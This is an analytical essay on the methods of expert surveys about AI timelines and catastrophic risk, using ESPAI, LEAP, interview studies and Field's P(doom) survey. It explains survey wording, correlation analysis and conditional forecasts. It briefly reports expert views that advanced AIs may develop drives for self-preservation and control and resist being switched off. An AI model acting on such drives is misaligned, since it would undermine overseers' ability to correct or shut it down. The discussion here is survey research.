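Bundling is harder to fix. Someone who expects brilliant software but clumsy robots has to decide which matters more, and the answer won't show how they decided. Surveys can instead ask about each feature separately. In 2023, Grace and colleagues asked how likely it was that at least some leading AI systems in 2043 would have each of 11 traits. The median answer was at least an even chance for every trait except taking actions to attain power. Separate probabilities give more detail, but they don't show which traits respondents expect to occur together, and Mowshowitz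 complains that the answers aren't consistent with one another.

The number and order of the scenarios may also affect the answers. People who are unsure often choose the middle of three options. The institute could show a random half of the panel a fourth scenario in which AI hardly improves after 2025. If panelists choose by content, the new scenario should take support mainly from "slow", and "moderate" should hardly change. If they favor the middle, "moderate" should lose support and "slow" should gain some.

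### A share of the panel is not a probability

Panelists predicted "what percent of LEAP panelists will choose" each scenario at the end of 2030. When the institute announced the results, it reported these predictions as if they were probabilities of the scenarios themselves, saying that the average expert saw a 23% chance of the rapid scenario and a 28% chance of the slow one.

This is a *panel-judged question*, a forecasting question that a group of experts later settles by giving its opinion. No instrument can measure whether progress was "rapid", but the institute can count how many panelists say it was and reward the people who predicted that count. But a share of votes is different from a probability. For example, a candidate whom pollsters expect to win 55% of the vote, give or take three points, has about a 95% chance of winning a two-way race.

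Three invented panelists show how far apart the two can be in LEAP's case:

| Panelist's belief about 2030 | Expected share choosing "rapid" | Chance that most of the panel chooses "rapid" |
|---|---|---|
| Progress will certainly be moderate, but 23% of the panel will call it rapid | 23% | 0% |
| There is a 23% chance of a leap that everyone calls rapid, and otherwise nobody will | 23% | 23% |
| There is a 38% chance of a world that 60% of the panel calls rapid, and otherwise nobody will | 23% | 38% |

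All three would answer 23%. In general, if *p* is the probability of a rapid world, *a* is the share who would choose "rapid" in such a world, and *b* is the share who would choose it in any other, then

expected share = p × a + (1 − p) × b

The expected share equals *p* for every value of *p* only if *a* is 100% and *b* is zero, which means the whole panel always recognizes which world it is in. That is unlikely, given how much people disagreed about AI in 2025. If *a* is 80% and *b* is 15%, an expected share of 23% implies that *p* is 12%.

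Panelists may not have reported an expected share either. Suppose a panelist sees a 51% chance of an unmistakable leap, after which everyone would choose "rapid", and a 49% chance of almost no progress, after which no one would. The average share choosing "rapid" is 51%, but the most likely share is 100%, and the words "what percent" don't specify which to give. The choice could depend on how the institute scores forecasts. The best answer is 51% if the penalty grows with the square of the error and 100% if it grows in proportion to the error.

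In November 2025, critics objected that the announcement had left out the words "best matching", and the institute soon agreed to add them. Critics also objected that the numbers weren't probabilities. The report's author at first defended calling them that, arguing that forecasters have long used the judgment of a crowd to settle questions that have no measurable answer. But later that month the institute changed the text. It now reports that the average expert thinks 23% of panelists will say the world most closely mirrors the rapid scenario.

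The correction is accurate, but readers still don't know how likely experts think the rapid scenario is. The institute could find out by asking for the probability of a definite event: "What is the chance that more panelists will choose 'rapid' than either of the other scenarios?" The panel's choices would still determine the right answer, so the institute could still reward accuracy. A panelist who expects a steady 23% minority to choose "rapid" would now answer close to zero.

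### What 25 researchers said in interviews

*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 of the 182 researchers invited. The interviews took place in August and September 2025, lasted 40 to 60 minutes each, and covered AI that contributes to AI research, possibly to the point where each generation of systems designs a better one. Seven interviewees worked at leading AI companies, four had left such companies, nine were academics, and the others worked elsewhere in industry or at nonprofits.

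Seventeen of the 25 respondents described much the same path, in which AI gets very good at programming, takes over parts of research while people set the direction, and eventually runs whole research projects by itself. They disagreed about how hard the last step is. Fifteen distinguished carrying out experiments from coming up with good ideas, and often expected the ideas to be harder to automate. Two thought the real obstacle was telling good ideas from bad ones.

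The researchers interviewed also disagreed about who will get to use the best systems, which the ESPAI and LEAP questions described above don't cover. Several expected companies to keep AI that can do research for themselves, because selling access would help competitors and use up scarce computing power. One thought $100,000 of computing might replace $1 million of researchers' pay. Others thought companies would have to sell access because they need revenue to satisfy investors. These two futures are very different, and a survey team could now ask respondents whether they expect companies to rent out their most capable systems or keep them from the public.

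The paper's numbers deserve less trust than its descriptions, because the abstract and the results are inconsistent. According to the abstract, 17 of 25 participants expected the most capable systems to be increasingly reserved for internal use. In the results, half of the 20 who gave a clear answer expected this, six gave mixed answers and four expected public release. The concentration of power is also listed in the abstract as one of the two concerns participants raised most often. In the results, it came up in six interviews, compared with 18 for the worry that automated research would amplify every other risk and 17 for the worry that society would fail to keep up.

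Differences in how the team sorted the answers may explain some of this. One author developed the categories and applied them alone, but for the charts, the team had Anthropic's Claude classify each transcript. Field and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't calculate how often two readers would agree.

Counting the interviews in which a concern came up can also miss people who share it. Six participants brought up the concentration of power as a worry, but some of the other 19 might have said the same if the interviewer had asked. Some of the agreement about the path may come from the interviewer's prompts. Participants heard a definition of an intelligence explosion as a process that eventually needs no human intervention, and the interviewer described *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid progress, to anyone who hadn't read it.

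The researchers at leading companies mostly saw a clear path to automated AI research, while academics more often saw major obstacles. One participant said that academics who raise the subject risk being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". LEAP's much larger panel doesn't show such a split. The Forecasting Research Institute compared computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy experts in pairs, and only 7.8% of the comparisons were statistically significant, when chance alone would produce about 5%. Both results may be right, because only 20 of LEAP's 76 industry experts worked at five leading AI companies. But the interview team found ten of its participants through personal contacts and recommendations, so the split could also reflect whom the team knew.

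### Questions about a fully automated economy

A survey team could ask about 400 randomly chosen respondents a few free-text questions, which would allow answers as open as those in an interview but from many more people. The opening should set the same date and technology for everyone, so that answers differ only in the world people picture: "Suppose that machines have been able to do every job better and more cheaply than people for ten years. Describe the world you think most likely, not the one you hope for."

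1. "Roughly what share of adults do paid work, and what do most of them do?"
2. "Who or what makes the most important decisions in governments and large companies? Could ordinary people overturn them?"
3. "What do most people live on, and who or what provides it?"
4. "How likely is it that the world would look roughly like this, from 0% to 100%?"

Each text question needs a button for "I have never thought about this", since that will be true of many respondents. The first page also needs a button for "There would be no people left", because anyone who expects extinction can't sensibly answer the remaining questions.

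Readers would then give each answer one code per question:

| Question | Code | When to use it |
|---|---|---|
| Who works | Most people | More than half of adults do paid work |
| | Some people | Between a tenth and a half do |
| | Hardly anyone | Less than a tenth do |
| Who decides | People | People decide, and machines advise or carry out orders |
| | People in name | People approve what machines propose and rarely refuse |
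| | A few people | A small group rules through machines it controls |
| | Machines | Machines decide, and people can't overrule them |
| What people live on | Wages | Most income comes from work |
| | Property | Most comes from shares, land or other assets |
| | Public payments | Most comes from a government |
| | Free goods | Things are so cheap that income hardly matters |
| | Too little | Many people can't meet their basic needs |
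| Any of these | Unclear | The reader would have to guess |

A respondent might write, "Nobody needs a job. The state taxes the AI firms and sends everyone a check. Parliament still votes, but it nearly always does what the systems recommend." A reader would code this as "hardly anyone", "people in name" and "public payments". If the answer lacked its last sentence, the code for who decides would be "unclear". Readers will be tempted to write "people" in that case because the state still collects taxes, so the instructions should forbid it.

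Two readers should code every answer separately, without seeing the respondent's HLMI date or probability of extinction. A reader who knows that someone fears extinction may find machine rule in an ambiguous sentence. The team can then calculate Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement that allows for luck:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

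Suppose the readers agree on 80% of the answers about who decides, and each uses the four main codes for 50%, 30%, 15% and 5% of them. By chance they would agree on 0.50² + 0.30² + 0.15² + 0.05², or 36.5%, so kappa is about 0.69. That is good enough for reporting broad shares, but the team should check which codes the readers confuse. If they keep mixing up "people" and "people in name", the team should merge the two codes or rewrite the question. A language model could be an additional reader, provided the team publishes how often it agrees with the human readers.

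If 400 people each write three answers of about 60 words, each reader will have 72,000 words to read, which takes roughly five hours before any coding. In the next round, the team could turn the codes into multiple-choice options for half of the sample and keep the text boxes for the other half, to check whether the list influences people's answers.

The results should show how often the codes occur together as well as how common each one is, because the same code can describe very different futures. "Hardly anyone works" describes a life of leisure if people still make the decisions and live on public payments, but something much worse if machines make the decisions and many people have too little.

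## Measuring which beliefs go together

ESPAI's published dates and risk estimates don't show whether the people who expect high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) soon are also the ones who fear it. Suppose half the researchers expect HLMI in 2035 and half in 2060, while half put the risk at 1% and half at 20%. The half who say 20% could be the same people who expect HLMI in 2035, those who expect it in 2060, or an even mix. A survey that publishes dates and risks separately would report the same results in all three cases.

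If researchers who expect HLMI sooner also worry more about it, people who argue about the danger may be disagreeing about timing, and evidence about timing could bring them closer together. If the two beliefs are unrelated, researchers might remain as divided over the danger as before, even if they learned that HLMI was five years away.

### Ranks instead of years

A correlation summarizes how two sets of answers are related as a number from −1 to 1. In this section, a positive correlation between timing and risk means that people who expect HLMI sooner tend to give higher estimates of risk.

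The most common version, Pearson's correlation, uses the answers as they stand. That works badly for ESPAI's dates, because Grace and colleagues record "never" as 100 million years, and one such answer would swamp hundreds of ordinary ones. *Spearman's rank correlation* avoids the problem by replacing each answer with its position in the list. Here are five invented researchers:

| Years until HLMI | Risk of catastrophe | Rank (soonest = 5) | Rank (riskiest = 5) | Difference, *d* |
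|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 20% | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| 15 | 30% | 4 | 5 | −1 |
| 25 | 5% | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 60 | 10% | 2 | 3 | −1 |
| Never | 1% | 1 | 1 | 0 |

With *n* people and no ties,

rank correlation = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (n × (n² − 1)) = 1 − (6 × 4) / (5 × 24) = 0.8

Real answers contain many ties because many people write 5% or 10%. People who tie each get the average of the ranks they occupy, and the team then calculates Pearson's correlation on the ranks.

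Pearson's correlation on the original answers is 0.58, and it depends almost entirely on the researcher who said "never". Shuffling the other four researchers' risk estimates among them would leave it unchanged.

A rank correlation only measures how consistently answers to one question rise or fall as answers to another rise. If people who expect HLMI within ten years are either very worried or very hopeful about it, and everyone else is in the middle, the correlation can be zero even though the two beliefs are closely related. A *cross-table* would show this pattern. Each row contains people who gave similar answers to one question, and the columns show how they answered the other.

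### Who wants to slow down

In 2023 AI Impacts asked what rate of AI progress over the next five years would make respondents most optimistic for humanity's future. Of the 675 who answered, 35% chose slower progress, 27% the current speed and 38% faster progress. Mowshowitz thought this made sense if HLMI is as far off as 2047. He wanted to see the answers broken down by timeline, and guessed what they would look like:

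- People who think AI of this kind could plausibly arrive within 10 years want to slow down.
- People who think that highly unlikely, but think it might arrive within 25 years, want roughly the current pace.
- People who are almost certain it is more than 25 years away want to speed up.

The bottom row of the table below has the real percentages. The other rows are made up to show one way the answers could look if Mowshowitz is right.

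| Even chance of HLMI | People | Slower | Current speed | Faster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Within 10 years | 110 | 50% | 25% | 25% |
| In 10 to 25 years | 140 | 32% | 36% | 32% |
| After 25 years | 166 | 27% | 20% | 53% |
| Everyone | 416 | 35% | 27% | 38% |

In this example, support for slowing down is 23 points higher in the top row than among people who expect HLMI to take more than 25 years, with a margin of error of about 12 points. A sample of this size could be enough to detect a difference that large, but could easily miss one half as large.

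The table sorts people by the date by which they give HLMI a 50% chance, which isn't quite what Mowshowitz described. Someone who gives HLMI a 15% chance within 10 years and a 50% chance within 30 might well say that it could plausibly arrive within 10, but the table puts them with the people who expect it late. A second version should therefore sort people by the probability they give to HLMI within 10 years. The team would have to decide how high a probability counts as "plausibly" before looking at the results, so that it couldn't pick whichever threshold produced the neatest pattern.

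Even a perfect match wouldn't show that timelines determine how fast people want AI to progress. People who expect HLMI soon may want to slow down only because they are also more worried. Nearly everyone in the 2023 survey gave a probability for an extremely bad outcome, so a team could divide each row into people who gave it at least 10% and people who gave it less. If the rows still differ among similarly worried people, timelines probably matter in their own right. But this split would leave six groups of about 70 people each, so only a large difference would be visible.

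Cross-tables could also help with another of Mowshowitz's puzzles. He says anyone who sees a 10% chance of extinction should be extremely concerned about it, yet the scenario that caused the most concern in 2023 was false information such as deepfakes. He suggests that respondents may have been thinking about superhuman AI in one question and ordinary AI in another. A table could show how many of the people who gave extinction at least a 10% chance also chose "extreme concern" for a powerful AI system with the wrong goals causing a catastrophe. If few did, many respondents probably had different kinds of AI in mind for the two questions. If most did, the apparent inconsistency comes from comparing averages across different people.

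Another 2023 question asked respondents how much they disagreed with the typical AI researcher about when HLMI would exist. Of 671 people, 44% said "not much", 46% "a moderate amount" and 10% "a lot". A table of these answers against people's own dates would show whether those who think they are outliers gave unusual dates.

### What random assignment costs

Correlations and cross-tables can only use people who answered both questions. If the survey software assigns each question independently,

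expected overlap = respondents × share who answered question A × share who answered question B

In 2023, 1,714 of the 2,778 respondents (62%) gave usable answers about HLMI, and 1,321 (48%) answered the general extinction question, so about 30% of respondents, or 815 people, should have answered both. When the true correlation is close to zero, the standard error of the estimated correlation is about 1/√(n − 1), where n is the number of people who answered both questions. The margin of error is twice the standard error.

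| Questions | Answers to each | Expected overlap | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI date and "extremely bad" outcome | 1,714 and 2,704 | 1,668 | 0.02 |
| HLMI date and extinction, general wording | 1,714 and 1,321 | 815 | 0.04 |
| HLMI date and preferred speed | 1,714 and 675 | 416 | 0.05 |
| HLMI date and extinction within 100 years | 1,714 and 655 | 404 | 0.05 |
| Full automation date and extinction, general wording | 774 and 1,321 | 368 | 0.05 |
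| Dates for two particular tasks | about 250 each | about 22 | 0.22 |

These are expected overlaps, so anyone who uses the public data should first count how many people answered both questions. If people who were asked one question were never asked the other, the overlap could be zero, as seems to have happened with HLMI and full automation of labor.

If the expected figures are about right, the 2023 survey is large enough to answer the main question. With 815 people, a measured correlation of 0.2 would have a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.13 to 0.27. Random assignment leaves far fewer people who answer both questions when each question goes to a small share of respondents. If two questions are each assigned independently to a tenth of the sample, only about a hundredth gets both.

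Survey teams can avoid much of this loss by assigning important pairs of questions to the same people. If AI Impacts had sent the general extinction question only to people who also got the HLMI question, 1,321 people would have answered both instead of 815, without anyone answering more questions on average. The same change would have raised the overlap for the preferred-speed question from 416 to 675. But then nobody who was asked about full automation would have answered the general extinction question. So a team has to decide which comparisons matter most before it programs the survey.

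When the same person answers two questions, the first answer may also influence the second. Someone who has just predicted HLMI within ten years may feel that a 1% risk estimate looks careless and write 5% instead. As with the two extinction wordings, placing several pages between the questions should reduce this effect, and randomizing their order would show how much of it remains.

### Why measured correlations can be too small or too large

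People's answers vary somewhat by chance. A question's *reliability* is the share of the variation in its answers that comes from lasting differences between people. If nobody's opinion has changed, reliability equals the correlation between the same people's answers on two occasions.

Random error hides part of the relationship between two beliefs, an effect that statisticians call *attenuation*:

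measured correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of question A × reliability of question B)

If the true correlation is 0.5 and both reliabilities are 0.6, the square root of the reliabilities' product is 0.6 and the measured correlation is only 0.3. A team that found 0.3 might call the relationship weak when it is fairly strong. Adding respondents doesn't help, because it only gives a more precise estimate of 0.3.

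A team can correct for attenuation if it knows the reliabilities. The proposed test of the conjunction fallacy has one group answer the general extinction question twice, and the correlation between their two answers would estimate the question's reliability. But people may remember what they wrote ten minutes earlier, which would make the question look more reliable than it is and the correction too small. Asking again a few weeks later would be better. The correction also widens the margin of error. Dividing 0.3 by 0.6 recovers the true correlation of 0.5, but increases the margin from 0.07 to about 0.12.

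Mixing answer formats adds further error. AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* reports an averaged HLMI forecast of 29 years for people asked for years and 46 years for people asked for probabilities. The gap was just as large in 2023. If a team ranks everyone in a single list, a researcher's position depends partly on which format the software assigned. A better method is to rank people only against others who had the same format, calculate a correlation for each group and average the two. Each correlation would rest on about 400 people, but the average would be about as precise as a single correlation from all 815. The team also wouldn't need to fit curves, because it could use the year given for a 50% chance of HLMI in one group and the probability of HLMI within 20 years in the other.

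Keeping the formats separate also helps to detect a correlation that comes from answering style. Some people give high percentages whatever the question. In the fixed-years format, they give high probabilities to both HLMI within 20 years and extinction, so they seem to expect HLMI soon and to fear it. In the fixed-probabilities format, people give their HLMI date as a number of years, so a tendency to give high percentages can't make it earlier. If the correlation is much stronger in the fixed-years group, answering style is a likely reason. With about 400 people per format, the two correlations would have to differ by about 0.14 to be distinguishable from chance.

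Two beliefs can also go together because something else influences both. In 2023, respondents who had studied in Asia as undergraduates expected HLMI about 11 years earlier than everyone else, and their median probability of extinction was also higher. Even if the two beliefs were unrelated within every region, combining the regions would produce a correlation between expecting HLMI earlier and giving a higher probability of extinction. Calculating the correlation separately for each region would remove this effect, but not the effects of anything the survey didn't measure.

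A team that tests enough pairs will also find some correlations by luck. The 2023 survey asked about 11 worrying scenarios and 11 traits of future AI systems, which makes 121 scenario-trait pairs. If none were related, about six would still pass the usual 5% test for statistical significance. A team can limit this by naming in advance the few pairs it cares about and reporting the results for all of them, including those that show no correlation. Grace and colleagues preregistered their 2023 analysis, so adding a short list of correlations to the next plan should be easy.

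### AI as a tool and AI as an agent

In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) measured how experts' beliefs about AI go together. He emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had written machine-learning papers for the NeurIPS conference, and 111 took part. Participants rated their agreement with nine statements on a five-point scale and their familiarity with eight technical concepts. They also said when people *should* build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which Field defined as AI that does scientific and technical research better than the best human scientists.

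Field found two clusters of beliefs. In the "controllable tool" cluster, people who agreed that future AIs will be tools without goals of their own also tended to agree that catastrophic risks are overstated and that "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly". In the "uncontrollable agent" cluster, people expected advanced AIs to develop drives for self-preservation and control, and thought technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

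People who saw AI as a tool also wanted AGI sooner. Those who wanted it "soon" averaged 3.4 out of 5 on the statement about turning AIs off, and those who never wanted it averaged 1.8. So how fast people want AI to progress seems related to how dangerous they think it is. But Mowshowitz's conjecture is about when people *expect* AGI, which Field's question about desired timing doesn't measure.

The closest Field came was the statement "AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about". About 42% agreed, and he describes this belief as highly correlated with others. But the statement combines a date with a judgment about worry. Someone who expects AGI in 2040 but isn't concerned about it might agree, while someone who expects it in 2080 and is terrified would disagree. Part of the statement's correlation with other statements about danger therefore comes from its wording, which already asks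 about worry.

A few unusual respondents also make the clusters look stronger. Safety researchers averaged 1.57 on the statement that catastrophic risks are overstated and 1.29 on the one about turning AIs off, while academics and industry staff together averaged about 3.3 and 2.9. The safety researchers' averages are all multiples of one seventh, so they probably come from only seven people. Field recruited most of them from a fellowship to which he also belonged. Because roughly a tenth of the sample differs this much from the rest on both statements, the answers would have a correlation of about 0.15 even if they were unrelated within each occupation. Field's chart of the clusters includes only correlations of at least 0.25, so the safety researchers can't fully explain them. But the correlations among other AI researchers are probably weaker than the published ones.

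Chance correlations are a smaller problem for the clusters. Nine statements, eight concepts and the desired date make 153 possible pairs. With 111 people, about eight pairs would pass the 5% test by chance, but only about one would reach a correlation of 0.25.

Single results below that level are less reliable. People who knew more about "instrumental convergence" were less likely to think the risks overstated, with a correlation of −0.23. The term refers to the idea that AIs with very different goals would pursue some of the same sub-goals, such as staying switched on. Field suggests that some skepticism comes from not knowing the research, but the correlation could also arise because worried people have more reason to read it.

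*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports a different pattern in the audience at the Harvard event on AI risk. Beforehand, people's familiarity with the arguments had no significant correlation with their estimates of the risk. Afterwards, those who had known less tended to give higher estimates (a correlation of −0.25). The 89 participants had chosen to attend, so people who knew little and didn't care were probably missing, which could hide a relationship that exists among researchers. Still, a correlation that can appear within an evening is poor evidence of a permanent divide between informed and uninformed people.

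### Do people who expect HLMI soon fear it more?

Grace and colleagues' paper on the 2022 and 2023 rounds doesn't report a correlation between HLMI dates and risk. What it and other surveys offer is comparisons between groups, and these point in different directions:

- Respondents who had studied in Asia combined earlier dates with a higher median for extinction, though not for an extremely bad outcome.
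- In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, AI experts expected faster progress on benchmarks than superforecasters did, and they also gave extinction from AI a higher probability.
- Between 2022 and 2023 the forecast for HLMI moved much earlier, but the mean probability of an extremely bad outcome fell.

None of these comparisons can establish which beliefs go together in individuals, because a relationship between group averages may not hold for the people within the groups. Respondents from Asia could give earlier dates and be more worried on average, even if those among them who gave the earliest dates were the least worried. Assuming that individuals follow the group pattern is known as the *ecological fallacy*.

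The public data from 2023 could give a much better answer, though it would depend on which risk question the analyst used. The chance of extinction from AI within 100 years depends on whether HLMI arrives in that time. Suppose two researchers both think HLMI would carry a 10% risk, and that AI is harmless without it. One gives HLMI a 90% chance of arriving within the century and the other gives it 30%:

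0.90 × 0.10 = 9%, and 0.30 × 0.10 = 3%

The researcher with the earlier timeline looks three times as worried, although the two consider HLMI equally dangerous. That arithmetic alone could produce a positive correlation with answers to this question.

Respondents answer the question about an extremely bad outcome on the assumption that HLMI will exist, so it largely avoids the problem. It also has the largest overlap with the HLMI dates. If timing correlates with extinction within 100 years but not with an extremely bad outcome, people who expect HLMI early are more worried mostly because they think it is more likely to arrive within the 100 years. If timing correlates with both, they probably also think HLMI itself is more dangerous.

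### One person's forecast under two conditions

A correlation compares different people, so it doesn't show what any one of them thinks would happen if HLMI came sooner or later. To find that out, researchers have to ask for a *conditional forecast*, the probability of one event assuming another occurs.

Two invented researchers, Ana and Ben, show how different the answers can be:

| | Ana | Ben |
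|---|---|---|
| Chance of HLMI by 2035 | 80% | 10% |
| Risk of catastrophe if HLMI comes by 2035 | 5% | 40% |
| Risk of catastrophe if it doesn't | 2% | 20% |
| Overall risk | 4.4% | 22% |

Each overall risk is an average of the two conditional ones, weighted by how likely the researcher thinks each case is. Ana's is 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 2% = 4.4%.

Ana expects HLMI sooner than Ben does and is less worried, so across these two people the correlation between early dates and risk is negative. Both think catastrophe is at least twice as likely if HLMI comes by 2035 as it is if HLMI doesn't. The correlation is negative because Ben is more pessimistic than Ana in either case. Someone who saw only their dates and overall risks might wrongly conclude that researchers think fast progress is safer.

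Three questions would be enough to build such a table for real respondents:

1. "What is the probability that HLMI will be feasible by the end of 2035?"
2. "Suppose that it is. What is the probability that AI will cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment?"
3. "Suppose instead that HLMI is not feasible by the end of 2035. What is that probability now?"

The answers also provide a coherence check. If a respondent gives an overall probability of extinction elsewhere in the survey, it should lie between their two conditional answers. For example, an overall probability of 5% is inconsistent with 10% if HLMI comes by 2035 and 8% if it doesn't.

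Conditional answers can be misread because the condition can change more than the date. HLMI that arrives by 2035 will probably come from methods similar to today's, which a respondent may think are easier to control than whatever might replace them. That respondent could give a lower risk for early HLMI and still believe that deliberately delaying it would make the world safer. A question meant to inform policymakers should therefore name the policy: "Suppose governments agree on measures that delay HLMI by ten years. What is the probability of catastrophe?"

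Conditional forecasts are also hard to score. HLMI will either be feasible by the end of 2035 or not, and forecasts for the case that doesn't happen can never be checked.

### Disagreement about pace and disagreement about effects

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) used conditional forecasts to investigate why people disagree. The respondents were academic economists, employees of AI companies, AI policy researchers, superforecasters and members of the American public. They predicted economic growth, the share of people working or looking for work, and other features of the US economy for 2030 and 2050, once with everything taken into account and again assuming slow, moderate or rapid AI progress by 2030. They also gave the probability of each scenario.

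The median overall growth forecast was 2.5% a year in every group, compared with typical outside forecasts of 2.0% for the medium run and 1.7% for the long run. Economists' overall forecasts were fairly close together, but they disagreed much more about what would happen if AI progress were rapid. In that case, they expected growth of 3.5% a year and a fall in the share of people working or looking for work from 62% now to 55% by 2050.

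A *variance decomposition* divides disagreement among its sources. One simple way to do this is to give everyone the same answer to one question and see how much disagreement remains. Take four invented economists who all expect 2% growth unless AI progress is rapid:

| | Chance of rapid progress | Growth if rapid | Overall forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economist A | 20% | 3% | 2.2% |
| Economist B | 20% | 8% | 3.2% |
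| Economist C | 40% | 3% | 2.4% |
| Economist D | 40% | 8% | 4.4% |

The four economists disagree mainly about what rapid AI progress would do to the economy, and much less about how likely it is. If they all gave rapid progress the average chance of 30%, their forecasts would be 2.3%, 3.8%, 2.3% and 3.8%, which leaves 75% of the original variance. If they kept their own chances but all expected the average growth of 5.5% under rapid progress, their forecasts would be 2.7%, 2.7%, 3.4% and 3.4%, which leaves 16%. The remaining 9% comes from the way the two beliefs multiply.

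Karger and colleagues' decomposition suggests the same about real experts. They disagree about the long-run economy mostly because they have different beliefs about the effects of highly capable AI, and less because they have different beliefs about how fast AI will advance. This contradicts the view, which Karger and colleagues attribute to Cunningham (2025), that disagreement about the pace of progress matters most. Karger and colleagues also found more disagreement within groups than between them.

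The finding depends on what the study counts as pace. Its scenarios describe what AI can do by 2030, but some of the forecasts are for 2050. Two economists who both assume rapid progress by 2030 may have very different ideas of what AI will be able to do twenty years later, and a decomposition based on these scenarios would count that as a disagreement about effects. It would count disagreements about adoption the same way, since the instructions reminded respondents that regulation, social norms or practical difficulties could delay the use of capable systems. Yet many people would say that economists who disagree about how slowly companies will start using capable AI are disagreeing about pace.

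The 2023 ESPAI answers suggest that the result for economic growth might also hold for catastrophe, though this shouldn't be assumed. Even when told to assume that HLMI will exist, 42% of respondents gave an extremely bad outcome less than a 5% chance, while 38% gave it at least 10%. Doubts about whether HLMI will ever arrive can't explain that split, but disagreement about when it arrives could, because the question sets no date. With a few hundred answers to the three questions about 2035, a team could test this by substituting the same probability of early HLMI into every respondent's answers and measuring how much of the disagreement about catastrophe remains.

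## Separating a change of opinion from a change of sample or wording

The forecast date a survey reports can move between rounds because people changed their minds, different people answered, or the question changed. The date alone doesn't show which happened.

Suppose five researchers say when high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) will have an even chance of being feasible, and their median answer is 2060. The table shows three ways the next round could produce a median of 2050:

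| | Answers | Median |
|---|---|---|
| First round | 2045, 2050, 2060, 2075, 2100 | 2060 |
| Everyone now expects HLMI ten years sooner | 2035, 2040, 2050, 2065, 2090 | 2050 |
| The person who said 2100 doesn't reply, and a newcomer says 2040 | 2040, 2045, 2050, 2060, 2075 | 2050 |
| The new wording covers only 90% of tasks, which everyone expects ten years before the rest | 2035, 2040, 2050, 2065, 2090 | 2050 |

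New opinions and new wording produce the same five answers here, so no one could tell from the full data which caused the shift.

To separate the three causes, a team needs to put the old question to the original respondents again, and also to a random half of the new sample. The other half of the new sample gets the new question. Then

total change = opinion + sample + wording

- Opinion is the original respondents' date now minus their date then, both on the old question.
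- Sample is the new respondents' date minus the original respondents' date now, both on the old question.
- Wording is the new respondents' date on the new question minus their date on the old one.

The intermediate dates cancel out, so the three parts always add up to the total, whether the team uses means or medians.

### The move from 2060 to 2047

AI Impacts asked the same HLMI question in 2022 and 2023, so the wording probably didn't cause the 13-year shift between those rounds. But the sample changed a great deal. In 2022 the team invited a random half of the authors at two venues, and in 2023 it invited all the authors it could reach at six venues.

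Grace and colleagues checked whether adding new venues had shifted the forecasts by comparing two groups within the 2023 round: people who had published at the original venues, and people who had published only at the new ones. The groups' HLMI dates were 0.25 years apart, and their dates for full automation of labor (FAOL) were 6.3 years apart. About 42% of the people who opened the survey had published only at the new venues. Adding them can therefore have moved the HLMI date by only about 0.1 years and the FAOL date by less than three, compared with actual shifts of 13 and 48 years. The two groups' dates were also less than 0.6 years apart on 30 of the 32 older tasks. The largest gap was 4.5 years, for beating professional testers at all Atari games.

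A change in the mix of regions can't explain the HLMI shift either. If the 11-year gap between respondents who had studied in Asia and everyone else was similar in 2022, the date would have moved by only 11 years even if the share who had studied there had risen from 0% to 100%. In 2023 that share was about 39%.

These checks cover only characteristics that the team recorded. A researcher who ignored the survey in June 2022 might have answered in October 2023 because ChatGPT had made the subject seem urgent. If many people did that, the sample changed in a way that neither comparison would reveal. The response rates, 17% and then 15%, don't rule this out.

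A bias that stays the same in every round distorts the trend much less than it distorts any single round's forecast. Sarma and colleagues warn that expert surveys may overrepresent researchers who are optimistic about their field's potential. If the surveys do so equally in every round, each forecast date will be too early by about the same amount, but the change from one round to the next will be roughly right.

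Grace and colleagues also tested whether the shift could be due to chance in who replied. They used Yuen's test, which drops the most extreme answers from each group before comparing averages, so a few answers of "never" can't determine the result. Among the fixed-probabilities respondents, the shift in the HLMI date had a 95% confidence interval of 7.6 to 17.4 years, so chance is a very unlikely explanation (p = 0.0001). The same test found significant changes for only seven of the 32 tasks, all of which moved earlier.

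A significance test can't show whether individual researchers changed their minds, because a change in who answers can also produce a significant difference. But the wording stayed the same and the recorded changes in the sample explain very little of the 13-year shift, so most of it was probably a change of opinion.

A change in analysis can also move a forecast date. For the 2016 answers, AI Impacts' method, which averages the fitted curves, gives an HLMI date of 2061, while the method in *Forecasting AI Progress*, which takes the median of the curves' parameters, gives 2058. A team that changes its method should therefore reanalyze its old answers before comparing rounds, as *Forecasting AI Progress* did.

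### Who was missing in 2024

Between 2023 and 2024 the HLMI date moved another five years earlier, from 2047 to 2042. AI Impacts used the same six venues but removed 472 of the 2,052 people who replied, because it had invited them by mistake. If the 2023 results included a similar share of such people, removing them in 2024 could have created a shift by itself. Removing a share *r* of respondents, who on average expect HLMI *D* years later than the rest, makes the overall date earlier by roughly

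r × D

For this to explain all five years, *D* would have to be 5/0.23, or about 22 years. That seems large, but AI Impacts could settle the question by publishing the 2024 date with and without the people it removed.

According to Portfolio, the team also thinks that researchers at frontier AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies have published less and less at the venues from which the survey recruits. If company researchers expect HLMI sooner than other researchers do, their falling share of respondents makes the published date later and hides part of any shift toward earlier dates.

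Losing respondents who build the most capable AI systems probably has little effect on the trend. If their share of the sample fell from 10% to 5%, and they expected HLMI 15 years sooner than everyone else, the average forecast would move later by 0.05 × 15, or 0.75 years. Their absence matters more to anyone who wants to know what this group thinks, since a survey could leave them out even if the makeup of its sample never changed.

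A team can correct for changes in the mix of respondents by weighting each round as if every group had kept a fixed share:

adjusted change = sum over groups of (fixed share × change within the group)

Suppose respondents who studied in Asia expect HLMI 11 years sooner than other respondents do, and their share of the sample rises from 30% to 50%. The unadjusted average then moves 2.2 years earlier even if nobody has changed their mind. Weighting both surveys to the same shares reduces that change to zero. But weighting works only for groups that still reply. If a company's researchers stop publishing altogether, a survey that recruits published authors will have no answers from them to weight.

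### Following the same people

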